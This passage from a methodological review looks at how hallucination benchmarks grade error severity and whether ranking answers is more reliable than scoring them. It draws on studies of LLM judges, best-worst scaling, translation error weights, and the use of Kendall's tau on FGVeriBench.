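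The judges were also too harsh. One expert reviewed 340 answers with a score of 2.0 and thought a third of them deserved 0 or 0.5. The judges had penalized correct answers for being wordy, for rounding a number, or for calling a ruler an emperor when the reference answer had "king". In the pilot, they flagged every answer the human rater considered severe, but they flagged about five times as many answers in total.

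For some of the smaller models, the second judge often failed to return a score. Phi-3.5-mini got two scores on only 95 of 4,000 answers. When the benchmark averages two scores, an answer counts as an error if either judge finds even a small fault, so a missing score makes an error less likely to be caught. Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, has the lowest error rate in this run, 0.285, compared with 0.592 for Qwen3-Next-80B. This is more likely due to missing scores than to superior knowledge. The missing scores also make comparisons between small and large models less reliable at any cutoff.

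### How many answers did people score?

ERRORQUAKE reports that 85 of the 210 possible pairs of models had similar error rates but clearly different slopes, and that this result rests on human scoring. The result can't come from the 519 answers that the three people rated. There were about 35 of these answers per model, which implies 15 models and only 105 pairs. They also included too few errors to measure slopes precisely. If 60% of a model's 35 answers are errors, a slope of 1.0 has a 95% confidence interval of at least ±0.43. All 21 slopes lie between 0.57 and 1.31, so even the two most different models would probably have overlapping intervals.

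The makers also mention human scores for 186,521 answers, which would take one person about 3,100 hours at one minute per answer. But the appendix they cite for these scores contains results from LLM judges, with the number of pairs given as 30 or 31. In another appendix, they say it is not yet feasible to check the size result with human scores alone, yet in the summary they report that result on human data, with a correlation of −0.86. They also present figures for DeepSeek and Ministral as an example of human scoring, but these match the figures from the LLM judges. Because it is unclear who rated the 186,521 answers, it is safer to treat the benchmark's main results as coming from LLM judges.

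The number of questions is also inconsistent. According to its caption, the table of errors per million covers the 10,000-question run, but according to the accompanying text it covers a subset of 4,000. The text must be right, because the smallest rates in the table are about 250 per million, or one answer in 4,000. The figures for DeepSeek and Ministral come from this subset. In the full run, their error rates are 0.580 and 0.593, and their slopes are 0.595 and 0.991. The full run also has fewer than 10,000 scored answers per model. Dividing the number of errors by the error rate gives about 9,600 for most models and only about 7,150 for Gemma-3-27B.

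### Severity as distance from the right number

Arithmetic avoids disputes between judges. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, took questions with numeric answers and made errors of three sizes by adding or subtracting a random number:

| Subject | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, such as 46 × 53 | 1 to 9 | 10 to 99 | 100 to 999 |
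| Year of a historical event | 1 to 5 | 6 to 20 | 21 to 50 |
| How often a word appears in a list | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The researchers fed the correct and altered answers to Llama 3.1 8B and calculated three statistics from the model's internal activity. One, the attention score, reflects how strongly each piece of text attends to itself. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

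Worse errors were generally easier to detect. From level 1 to level 3, the AUROC of the attention score rose from 0.71 to 0.86 for multiplication, from 0.61 to 0.75 for history and from 0.58 to 0.65 for counting. Some other gains were tiny, such as the rise from 0.51 to 0.53 on counting for another statistic, the hidden score. That rise could easily be luck, since each figure is the best of the model's 32 layers.

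This is useful evidence that a detector can respond to the size of an error and not only to its presence. But the levels mean different things in different subjects. The products range from 1,600 to 3,481, so a level 3 multiplication error can be as small as 3%, while a level 1 error in counting a word that appears three times is 33%. The level also depends only on the number, so "1868" for the Suez Canal would be level 1 and "1902" level 3, whether or not the answer mentioned Harold Pym.

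When Yeats and colleagues pooled the three subjects, the AUROC for level 3 errors fell to between 0.56 and 0.60. Typical scores for correct answers differed so much between subjects that they obscured the difference in score between right and wrong answers. They fixed this by comparing each answer with copies in which the number was slightly higher or lower, which raised the pooled AUROC for level 1 errors to as much as 0.96.

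That is an impressive result for separating right answers from wrong ones, but it may not help with severity. A correct number stands out from its neighbors, which are all wrong. Numbers that are off by 50 and by 500 both have only wrong neighbors, so there is no obvious reason for one to stand out more than the other. The correction could therefore remove differences between severity levels along with differences between subjects.

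### The statement or its consequences

An answer's distance from the truth can be a poor guide to the harm it does. An error of ten units in an insulin dose might hurt someone, while an error of ten years in the date of a battle seldom will. Even among wrong answers to the same question, a plausible one can be more dangerous than an outlandish one. A student who reads that Harold Pym dug the Suez Canal in eleven months may get suspicious and look it up, but would probably copy the wrong date "1868" into an essay without checking. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) nonetheless uses an existing scale that rates false but plausible facts as "moderate" and complete fabrications as "alarming".

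Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) argue in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* that severity labels classify the text, while harm depends on what the reader does with it. A false claim that harms a reader who acts on it is harmless to one who notices the error. On their own scale, users rate how reliable a model's output seemed, which is useful for studying trust but can't replace a severity label. The researchers didn't check whether any of the answers were true, and a convincing falsehood could get an excellent rating.

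Medical researchers often grade errors by their likely consequences. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026), radiologists graded wrong diagnoses as low, moderate or high severity by the harm a patient could plausibly suffer. The researchers kept these grades separate from how often the errors occurred.

Separating errors by severity can change the results greatly. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, put 100 questions about orthodontics to five models. They found a hallucination in 89.8% of the 500 responses, but only 13.0% contained one that could change a patient's treatment. Most of the other hallucinations were citations they couldn't verify. The models' overall hallucination rates ranged from 73% to 100%, but their rates of clinically important errors ranged only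 from 10% to 16%, too close to tell any two models apart on 100 questions.

The 13.0% depends on how Allaf and Ozcan defined a clinically important error, so they also tried other definitions. The overall hallucination rate was 2.1 to 7.9 times the clinical rate, depending on the definition. Nearly half of the questions contained something invented, such as a treatment protocol that doesn't exist, so neither rate describes ordinary use.

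In their study, a response that described an invented protocol counted as clinically important only if it expressed no doubt. Clinically important errors appeared in 59 of 175 responses without hedging and in 1 of 50 with it, but they warn that the definition forced most of this difference and don't treat it as a finding. The same problem affects ERRORQUAKE, whose scale reserves its top two levels for fabrications. ERRORQUAKE reports that 39% of high-severity errors were fabrications, compared with none of the mildest ones, and concludes that severe errors differ in kind and not just in degree, but this result was largely built into the scale.

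Grading errors by their consequences requires deciding who the reader is. Allaf and Ozcan put unverifiable citations in their lowest tier, because a clinician who can't find a reference loses time but doesn't treat the patient differently. ERRORQUAKE gives an invented court case its highest score, and a lawyer who files a brief citing that case could be in serious trouble. Both ratings make sense, but they differ because they are based on different readers, so research into the sources themselves wouldn't settle the disagreement.

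A consequence scale may also not measure factuality at all. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, Doshi (2026) had three LLM judges rate answers to patients' questions from 0 to 5 by the risk of acting on them, whether or not they were correct. Advice to use a saline rinse gets 1, and "stop your insulin" gets 5. This is a sensible way to screen medical advice, but a high score doesn't mean anything in the answer is false.

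Doshi found almost no correlation between risk and hallucination rate (−0.065 over 300 responses) and concluded that the two are independent. The hallucination rate was the share of doctors' must-have points that a small inference model didn't find in the response, so it measured omissions more than false statements. A response that made every required point and then added a dangerous falsehood would have had a rate of zero. The result therefore doesn't show whether false answers are riskier than true ones.

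A factuality benchmark would probably work best with two labels. Annotators would first decide whether a claim is false, then rate how much harm the false claim could do to a specified reader. A hospital and a history website could share the true-or-false labels and use different versions of the harm rating.

### Making the levels comparable

Even after a severity scale specifies its reader, each subject needs its own anchors, because "off by ten" means different things for years, milligrams and word counts. A description of the consequence, such as "a reader who relied on this would have to redo the work", could apply to all of them. Translators already define severity by consequence, as in W3C's *MQM Terminology*, a glossary for grading translations, where an error's severity reflects its effect on the usability of the text.

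Anyone who adds or averages severities must also decide how far apart the levels are. The European Parliament's Directorate-General for Translation (2024) assigns 50 points to a minor error, 150 to a major one and 1,500 to a critical one that makes the text unfit for use. Thirty minor errors therefore count as much as one critical error. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) grade errors from 1 to 5 and add up the grades. To compare their results with older ones, they also count grades 4 and 5 as major errors worth 5 points and grades 2 and 3 as minor errors worth 1 point, ignoring grade 1.

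Suppose that one translation has a single critical error and another has three minor ones, which would be a 5 and three 2s on the five-point scale:

| Scoring rule | One critical error | Three minor errors | Worse translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the 1 to 5 grades | 5 | 6 | three minor errors |
| Converted to major and minor | 5 | 3 | one critical error |
| Directorate-General for Translation | 1,500 | 150 | one critical error |

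The annotators found the same errors each time, and only the distances between severity levels changed. Reporting an average severity in a hallucination benchmark also means choosing these distances, even if the numbers are averaged unchanged. On ERRORQUAKE's scale, a plain average would count eight trivial imprecisions the same as one invented court case.

Severity levels have an order but no fixed distances between them, so Doshi gives each response the highest severity found in it. But Doshi then averages the scores over three judges and then over 200 responses, which treats the distances as equal. A safer summary is the share of answers at or above each level, as in ERRORQUAKE's table of errors per million. This depends only on the order of the levels, and readers can decide how many slips are as bad as one fabrication.

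Who does the grading can matter as much as the scale. Popov and colleagues had in-house evaluators grade translations with nearly the same procedure as a large annual competition, but with stricter requirements for annotators. These evaluators spent a median of about two and a half minutes on each passage, compared with 34 seconds in the competition, and found about five times as many errors. Professional translators using the five-point scale took over six minutes and found seven times as many. They gave more than a quarter of those errors a 3, the middle grade. With only "major" and "minor" to choose from, they would have had to pick one or the other for each of these errors.

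LLM judges may need particular checking at the top of the scale. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, a clinician regraded 20 facts without seeing the grades from two language models. The clinician agreed with the models on 14 facts and never differed by more than one level, but agreed on only three of the seven facts that the models had graded as critical. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with the overly harsh judges in ERRORQUAKE. Mistaken grades at the top of the scale also distort a count of severe errors the most.

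## Why rank answers instead of scoring them

Severity scales cause so many disputes that it is tempting to give up on scores and ask only which answer is better. Huang, Yang and Arase did this for FGVeriBench because, they write, judging the relative order of answers is "significantly more reliable" than scoring each one separately. They cite no evidence, but the argument is an old one and has three steps:

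1. People use the same scale differently, so one person's 7 can be another person's 5.
2. Comparing two answers doesn't require a shared scale.
3. Relative order is therefore more reliable than absolute scores.

Steps 1 and 2 are largely right. Step 3 holds for only some tasks, and whether it holds depends a lot on how close the answers are in quality.

### One scale, many ways to use it

People often change their scores when they rate the same item again. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) had crowdworkers rate how positive or negative English words and phrases are, from −4 to 4. Some workers rated the same term twice, between a few minutes and a few days apart. They gave a different rating 37% of the time, and those ratings differed by an average of 1.27 points. When Tang and colleagues had crowdworkers repeat their ratings of news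 summaries after a week, the ratings changed by an average of 0.92 on a five-point scale. Neither paper reports how much people's answers change when they repeat a comparison, and those answers could drift as well.

Step 2 is close to a mathematical fact. If a reviewer's scores always rise with quality, they will put any two items in the right order, however strange the scale. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) proves that people's scores can also hold usable information beyond the order, which some researchers had denied.

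Suppose two reviewers each score one of two papers, assigned at random. One reviewer is lenient and would give the better paper 0.9 and the worse one 0.7. The other is strict and would give them 0.3 and 0.1. The lenient reviewer's paper always scores higher, so picking the higher score is right half the time, no better than tossing a coin. Wang and Shah instead trust the higher score more when the gap is larger. In one version of their rule, if the gap is $g$, they pick the higher-scoring paper with probability

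$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{g}{1+g}\right)$$

The rule is right 72% of the time when the lenient reviewer gets the better paper, where the gap is 0.8, and 36% of the time when that reviewer gets the worse paper, where the gap is 0.4. The average is 54%, and the proof shows that the rule beats a coin toss on average for any pair of reviewers whose scores rise with quality.

The gain from scoring is small, and there is none when one person sees all the items, as the students who checked FGVeriBench did. Scores are more useful for comparing answers to different questions, which a ranking can't do. Wang and Shah also make an exception for quick crowdsourcing tasks, in which people's scores may contradict their own rankings.

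Ranking answers still requires a shared criterion. People who weigh truth and informativeness differently will disagree about some pairs of answers, whether they rank or score them.

### Whether people compare more accurately than they score

People may make more mistakes when they score answers than when they compare them. Scores could therefore be less informative than comparisons, even though anyone can sort them into a ranking.

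Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, tested this with seven crowdsourcing tasks. They recruited 100 workers for each task and randomly assigned them either to compare items or to give each one a number. They then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors:

| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
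|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

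The last two tasks have no right answers, so their "errors" are disagreements between workers. Comparing was faster than scoring on all seven tasks and more accurate on six, but several of the margins are small and could be due to chance. The clearest gains were for circles and piano notes, where people can perceive a difference without being able to quantify it. Deciding whether "Venice" is a better answer than "Ponte Vecchio" seems more like judging taglines, the one task where scoring did slightly better.

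Shah and colleagues also combined responses from five people at a time on three of the tasks. For distances between cities, the order they recovered from comparisons had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the true order, against 0.09 for scores. When they estimated the quantities themselves rather than just their order, scores did about as well as comparisons on the spelling task and worse on the other two. So comparisons can be the better choice even when the goal is to estimate quantities.

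### Two choices among four items

Comparing every pair soon becomes impractical, since 100 items make 4,950 pairs. Best-worst scaling reduces the number of comparisons by having an annotator pick the best and worst from a small set of items, usually four.

Suppose the items are A, B, C and D, and the annotator picks A as best and D as worst. Then A beats B, C and D, and both B and C beat D. Two choices have settled five of the six pairs, leaving only B against C. With $n$ items, the best one wins $n-1$ pairs and the worst one loses $n-1$. The pair containing both appears in each count, so the number of settled pairs is

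$$2(n-1) - 1 = 2n - 3$$

Choosing the best and worst of three answers settles the order of all three pairs. A complete ranking of three answers, like those in FGVeriBench, therefore contains the same information as one best-worst judgment. With 16 answers, the two choices would settle only 29 of the 120 pairs.

Each item appears in several sets, alongside different items each time. Its score is the share of times annotators picked it as best minus the share of times they picked it as worst, so it runs from −1 to 1. This method turns simple choices into a numeric scale, so annotators don't have to assign scores themselves.

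Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared best-worst scaling with the nine-point scale on 3,207 words and phrases, collecting about 64,000 annotations with each method. To measure reliability, they split the annotations randomly into halves, computed scores from each half and correlated the two sets of ranks. This split-half reliability was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with 30% as many annotations. The gap was largest for positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", where reliability was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings.

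Using fewer annotations may not save working time, because each best-worst annotation covers four terms and each rating covers only one. *Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that best-worst scaling takes about 4.5 times as long as assigning categories. If that ratio applied here, 30% as many annotations would take 0.3 × 4.5 = 1.35 times as long as the ratings.

Han and colleagues sorted product reviews into 27 ordered groups through three rounds of best-worst choices, then tested whether simpler, cheaper methods could reproduce the order. A slider running from negative to positive came close, but the reviews ranged from one star to five, so many were easy to tell apart.

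### Ranking helps most when answers are close

Tang and colleagues provide the best evidence on factual accuracy. They had four models summarize each of 200 news articles, 100 from CNN/DailyMail and 100 from XSum. Three crowdworkers judged how consistent each summary was with its article. Under one method, they rated every summary from 1 to 5. Under the other, called best-worst scaling, they picked the most and least consistent of the four. The researchers also tried a ten-point rating scale and a weighted form of best-worst scaling, in which workers also scored from 1 to 3 how much the best summary differed from the worst.

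The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement on individual summaries, and split-half reliability, which here shows whether two halves of the annotations give the four models similar average scores. Both are multiplied by 100.

| Method | CNN/DailyMail, alpha | CNN/DailyMail, split-half | XSum, alpha | XSum, split-half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, 1 to 5 | 4.43 | 45.61 | 22.02 | 92.77 |
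| Best-worst choices | 15.82 | 87.65 | 24.77 | 90.31 |
| Ratings, 1 to 10 | 12.87 | 51.36 | 29.51 | 94.85 |
| Weighted best-worst choices | 29.31 | 92.48 | 30.62 | 92.98 |

On CNN/DailyMail, best-worst choices were far more reliable than five-point ratings. On XSum, the two methods were almost equally reliable, with ratings slightly ahead on split-half reliability. Tang and colleagues think this is because the CNN/DailyMail summaries were more alike. The models' average ratings there ranged only from 3.86 to 4.02, compared with 2.79 to 3.43 on XSum. A worker who thinks two summaries are both good can give each a 5, but best-worst scaling forces a choice.

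This explanation is plausible, but the split-half figures are weaker evidence than they look because they are correlations across only four models. On XSum, one model was clearly worse than the rest, which can produce a high correlation by itself. The difference between 92.77 and 90.31 means very little. Alpha is calculated from 400 summaries per dataset, and it was much higher for best-worst choices on CNN/DailyMail and slightly higher on XSum.

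Tang and colleagues also found that different workers gave conflicting labels to 87.8% of CNN/DailyMail summaries with five-point ratings and 74.7% with best-worst choices. Much of the difference arises because a summary can get any of five ratings but only three best-worst labels (best, worst or neither). Three people choosing at random would conflict on 96% of summaries with ratings and 84% with best-worst choices.

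On CNN/DailyMail, moving from a five-point to a ten-point scale raised alpha almost as much as switching to best-worst choices. On XSum, the ten-point ratings beat unweighted best-worst choices on both measures. A poor result for a five-point scale therefore doesn't show that scoring in general works poorly. A hybrid method had the highest alpha on both datasets. It asked workers for both an order and the size of a difference, which FGVeriBench doesn't record.

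None of the four methods got alpha much above 0.3. That may be tolerable for comparing four models, since errors on individual summaries tend to average out. But FGVeriBench needs the right order on each question, and three crowdworkers wouldn't reliably provide it with any of these methods.

If ranking helps most when answers are close, it should help FGVeriBench less than its makers suggest. The three answers to each question come from different classes, so most sets should be more like XSum than CNN/DailyMail. Those classes are also absolute labels, which the makers consider less reliable than relative ones, so the case for relative labels applies only to the final check of the order.

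### Adding levels to the scale

*Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (Roitero, Soprano and colleagues, 2020) found no benefit from a finer scale, although the ten-point result suggests that one might solve the problem without any ranking. About 600 American crowdworkers judged 180 statements by American and Australian politicians, using a search engine to look for evidence. Ten workers judged each statement on a three-level scale, ten on a six-level scale and ten on a slider from 0 to 100.

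All three scales agreed about equally well with the verdicts of professional fact-checkers. Agreement between workers was very low on all three, with alphas between 0.066 and 0.131. Many workers treated the slider as a much coarser scale. Multiples of ten made up 35% of the scores, and 0, 50 and 100 alone made up 23%. The slider also had the highest share of workers who failed the quality checks, at 22% compared with 12% on the three-level scale.

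In one comparison, Roitero and colleagues tested whether each worker put statements in the right order, but left out pairs the worker had given the same label. This favors the coarse scale, because such ties are its main weakness and are more common with three levels than with a hundred.

Averages of ten workers' judgments were much better than individual judgments, but they rarely separated neighboring levels of the fact-checkers' six-level scale, such as "false" and "barely true". When the researchers merged the six levels into two, the averages separated true statements from false ones on every scale. People could tell the extremes apart, but extra levels didn't help them distinguish the statements in between. The study didn't include a ranking task, so it can't show whether workers would have ordered those statements better by comparing them directly.

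### Language models that give everything the same score

LLM judges use very few of the scores available to them. When Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, asked GPT-5 to score chatbot answers from 0 to 100, it used only about 20 different scores. Across 7,000 pairs of answers to the same prompt, the two answers received the same score 59.8% of the time. When GPT-5 compared the two answers directly and was allowed to declare a tie, it did so only 3.9% of the time.

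Most of the extra decisions were good ones. There were 3,662 pairs on which the separate scores tied but the reference labels favored one answer. Direct comparison nearly always produced a winner for these pairs, and its accuracy was 78.5%. Landesberg also measured recovery, the share of the possible improvement over a random pick that a judge achieves:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of the judge's picks} - \text{quality of random picks}}{\text{quality of the best picks} - \text{quality of random picks}}$$

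It rose from 21.1% with separate scores to 61.2% with direct comparison. Both figures benefit from 500 pairs that included a deliberately unhelpful answer.

The judge also missed ties when it compared answers directly. The published counts imply that the reference labels tied on at least 524 of the 7,000 pairs (7.5%), while the judge declared about 270 ties, so it must have picked a winner in at least 250 of the tied pairs.

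With four answers per prompt, the results conflict. In an exploratory test on 3,741 prompts, with many comparisons missing, recovery was 51.3% for direct comparison and 20.7% for separate scores. But when Landesberg ran all six comparisons for each of 100 prompts with a smaller judge, GPT-4.1-mini, separate scores did better, at 26.2% to 12.3%, and used less than half as many tokens. Separate scores also did better in a trial with GPT-5 on 40 prompts, at 79.8% to 68.6%. GPT-5's separate scores had recovered only 21.0% on the main set of 5,000 prompts, so the small trials are weak evidence about the size of any advantage. They do show that a method that does better on pairs won't necessarily do better on larger sets.

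Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, ran a larger test in which GPT-4o-mini judged 232 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The model used two methods, rating each paper from 1 to 10 and comparing papers in pairs. The pairwise results were converted to ratings with the Elo system used in chess. The two methods ordered the papers about equally well. Their rank correlations with human reviewers' scores were 0.42 and 0.41.

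The methods placed the papers differently on the scale. Direct rating scored 97% of them between 6 and 8, and 87 papers tied for the highest score. With an acceptance threshold of 6, it rejected only 4.3% of the papers that human reviewers had scored below the threshold, compared with 66.4% for Elo. But when Huang and Zhou adjusted each method's threshold to reject the correct share of papers, direct rating agreed with the reviewers slightly better than Elo did across all 11,513 scored submissions. It also needed about a quarter as many model calls. Comparing papers improved the placement of the scores but not the order of the papers, and part of that improvement came from stretching the Elo ratings to fill the scale.

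This casts some doubt on the claim that relative order is more reliable, at least for LLM judges. Ties are still a problem for separate scores when someone has to pick one winner, as in best-of-N selection. Averaging several scores for each answer can also break ties. In one of Landesberg's tests, averaging five scores cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose by only three percentage points.

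### What a ranking gives up

When two answers are equally good, a forced choice between them is nearly random, but it looks the same in the data as a confident verdict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models compared 29 pairs of good answers, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the model's own majority, and on one question 56% did. When the models scored the answers separately on a ten-point scale, the average gap within a pair was only 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other. On average, a majority vote needed 11 repeats to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from all 50. A benchmark that records one ranking per question can't show which rankings would stay the same if the comparisons were repeated. Allowing ties would help, though GPT-5 chose ties less often than it should have.

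Ranking also discards the size of errors. In an example from Roitero and colleagues, experts label two statements "true" and "mostly true". One worker labels them "half true" and "barely true", and another labels them "false" and "pants on fire", the lowest level of the scale. Both workers have the order right, so they count as equally accurate under ranking, even though the second worker called two largely true statements false.

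Repeated comparisons can recover some of the lost information, because people disagree more about close pairs. The Bradley–Terry–Luce model, one of those that Shah and colleagues analyze, assumes that each item has a quality $q$ and that the chance of $i$ beating $j$ depends on the difference:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(q_i - q_j)/\sigma}}$$

where $\sigma$ reflects how noisy the judgments are. If 75% of people prefer one answer, the gap is about 1.1σ, and if 95% do, it is about 2.9σ. If everybody prefers "1869" to the Harold Pym story, the model can establish only that the gap is large. FGVeriBench has at most three votes on each order, from students who had already seen it, which is too little to estimate any gap.

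Even unlimited votes wouldn't make answers to different FGVeriBench questions comparable. Shah and colleagues point out that models that estimate scores from comparisons work only if a chain of comparisons connects every item to every other. In Kiritchenko and Mohammad's experiment, each term appeared in eight different sets, which connected all 3,207 terms and put them on one scale. FGVeriBench compares the three answers to a question only with each other, so its 1,679 sets of answers are not connected.

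Best-worst scaling could place answers to different questions on a common scale. Annotators would see four answers to four different questions, each with its reference answer, and pick the most and least serious errors. They would still have to decide whether naming the wrong architect is worse than giving the wrong year, but they wouldn't have to agree on what a score of 2.5 means.

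## Scoring a verifier against a ranking

FGVeriBench's labels contain only an order, so a verifier's result depends on how closely its own order matches. Huang, Yang and Arase report two measures. Precision@1 is the share of questions on which the verifier puts the most factual answer first. Kendall's tau uses every pair of answers. If a verifier puts $C$ pairs in the right order and $D$ pairs in the wrong order, then

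$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

so tau is 1 for a perfect order and −1 for a reversed one. Three answers make only three pairs, which leaves four possible values:

| Verifier's order, by labeled rank | Pairs right | Pairs wrong | Tau | Best answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1, 3, 2 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 | yes |
| 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 | no |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 | 2 | −1/3 | no |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 2 | −1/3 | no |
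| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 3 | −1 | no |

A verifier that guesses produces all six orders equally often, so its tau averages 0 and its Precision@1 is 33.3%.

Pairwise accuracy, $C/(C+D)$, is easier to interpret than tau and equals $(\tau+1)/2$. A tau of 0.5 means that 75% of the pairs are in the right order. DiVA's best average tau, on the three single-hop datasets, is 0.856, so it ordered about 93% of the pairs correctly.

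For the question about the famous bridge in Vivaldi's birthplace, the labeled order is Ponte di Rialto, Venice, Ponte Vecchio. Huang, Yang and Arase gave the question to a simple verifier, a language model working from memory, which ranked Ponte Vecchio first, Rialto second and Venice third. The model wrongly placed Ponte Vecchio, which is in Florence, in Venice. It ranked Rialto above Venice correctly but got both pairs that include Ponte Vecchio wrong, so tau is (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3. Precision@1 is 0.

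Two verifiers can have the same average tau but different Precision@1. For example, one verifier might always rank the best of three answers first and order the other two at random, while another always ranks the worst answer last and orders the other two at random. Both have an average tau of 2/3, but Precision@1 is 100% for the first and 50% for the second. The first is better for best-of-N selection, and the second is better for filtering out fabrications.

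Neither number applies to a larger set of candidates. If a verifier had an independent 93% chance of getting each comparison right, it would put the best of three answers first on 86% of questions (0.93²) but the best of 16 first on only 34% (0.93¹⁵). Real mistakes aren't independent, and 16 candidates often include several correct answers, so the actual drop would probably be smaller.

Both measures also leave out the verifier's reasons. On the question about the Roman god of the underworld, the same simple verifier wrote that "Hades" was the best answer, "Pluto" the next best and "Dis Pater" incorrect. Its final verdict, as printed, reversed that order to Dis Pater, Pluto, Hades. This matches the labels exactly and would earn full marks, although Huang, Yang and Arase present the case as a failure. The verdict may be a misprint, but a verifier can reach the right order by accident.

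### Perfect orders without a common scale

Huang, Yang and Arase also print the scores that DiVA gave to the answers to these two questions:

| Labeled rank | God of the underworld | Score | Famous bridge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dis Pater | 0.5409 | Ponte di Rialto | 0.4448 |
| 2 | Pluto | 0.4580 | Venice | 0.3479 |
| 3 | Hades | 0.2188 | Ponte Vecchio | 0.2119 |

The verifier ranks the answers to both questions correctly, but it scores Rialto, the best answer to one question, lower than Pluto, the second-best answer to the other. No single cutoff would therefore let an app show only top-ranked answers, because any cutoff low enough to accept Rialto also accepts Pluto. A cutoff of 0.3 would remove the third-ranked answer to each question, which might be enough for some purposes.

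DiVA may not have made a mistake. "Pluto" is true, though unhelpful, and may deserve a higher score than its rank suggests, but ranked labels can't show whether it does.

DiVA's training doesn't require scores from different questions to line up either. For two answers to the same question, let $f_+$ be the score of the more factual one and $f_-$ the score of the other. Training reduces the loss

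$$L = \max\left(0,\; 0.1 - (f_+ - f_-)\right)$$

Adding 0.2 to both scores doesn't change the loss, tau or Precision@1, and neither does using a different amount for each question. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the same property in reward models trained with a Bradley–Terry loss, whose scores need a separate calibration step before anyone can read them as probabilities.

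Even the gaps between DiVA's scores are weak evidence of severity. Once two scores are 0.1 apart in the right direction, the loss is zero and training doesn't push them further apart. The required gap is the same for a correct answer and a fabrication as for two answers that differ in a minor detail. Three of the four gaps between neighbors in the table are between 0.08 and 0.14.

Huang, Yang and Arase report accuracy on the binary version of their benchmark, but they describe the test as checking whether correct answers score higher than incorrect ones, and they don't give a cutoff. The result therefore doesn't show that one cutoff would work across questions.

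### When a verifier gives two answers the same score

One of the methods the paper compares with DiVA uses the same kind of search but writes a score from 1 to 10 for each answer. Choosing these scores at random would produce ties on 10% of pairs. Language models tend to produce ties much more often, because they give most answers one of a few high scores.

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 models score pairs of chatbot responses. GPT-4 had preferred one response in each pair. On a ten-point scale, Qwen2.5 70B gave the preferred response a higher score in 38.9% of pairs and an equal or higher score in 83.1%, so the two responses tied in about 44%. Even the rejected responses averaged between 7 and 8.

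Adding levels to the scoring scale doesn't reliably reduce ties. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that GPT-4o gave tied scores to 17% of pairs on a nine-point scale and 20% on a 99-point scale. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the share fell from 35% to 24%.

A better remedy is to use the probabilities behind the score. A model that writes "8" has usually given some probability to other scores too, and a weighted average includes them:

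$$\text{score} = \sum_k k\,p(k)$$

If a judge assigns 60% probability to a score of 8 and 40% to a score of 9, the weighted average is 8.4. If it assigns 60% to 8 and 40% to 5, the average is 6.8. Both answers would get an 8 if the judge reported only its most likely score. *TrustJudge* (2025) also uses averaging to avoid losing this information. Wang and colleagues found that, for pairs tied on the nine-point scale, the weighted average favored the right response 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama.

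Averaging helps less when a model writes an explanation before its score, because the explanation often leaves only one likely score. On one set of preferred and rejected responses, averaging raised Llama's accuracy by 7.1 percentage points without an explanation and by 3.1 with one. The 1-to-10 prompt used with FGVeriBench requires an explanation first, so averaging might not help much there.

### Several versions of tau

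If ties remain, the result depends on the version of tau. Let $T$ be the number of pairs that the verifier ties, and assume that the labels contain no ties, as in FGVeriBench. Suppose a verifier scores Rialto, Venice and Ponte Vecchio in one of three ways:

| Measure | Formula | Scores 9, 6, 2 | Scores 9, 9, 2 | Scores 9, 9, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau-a | $(C-D)/(C+D+T)$ | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Tau-b | $(C-D)/\sqrt{(C+D)(C+D+T)}$ | 1 | 0.82 | undefined |
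| Ties count as errors | $(C-D-T)/(C+D+T)$ | 1 | 0.33 | −1 |
| Ties left out | $(C-D)/(C+D)$ | 1 | 1 | undefined |
| Pairwise accuracy | $C/(C+D+T)$ | 100% | 67% | 0% |

Scores of 9, 9 and 2 can therefore produce results from 0.33 to 1, depending on how ties are handled. Tau-a equals the average result of breaking ties at random. Precision@1 also needs a rule for ties, since a tie for first place could count as a success, a failure or half a success.

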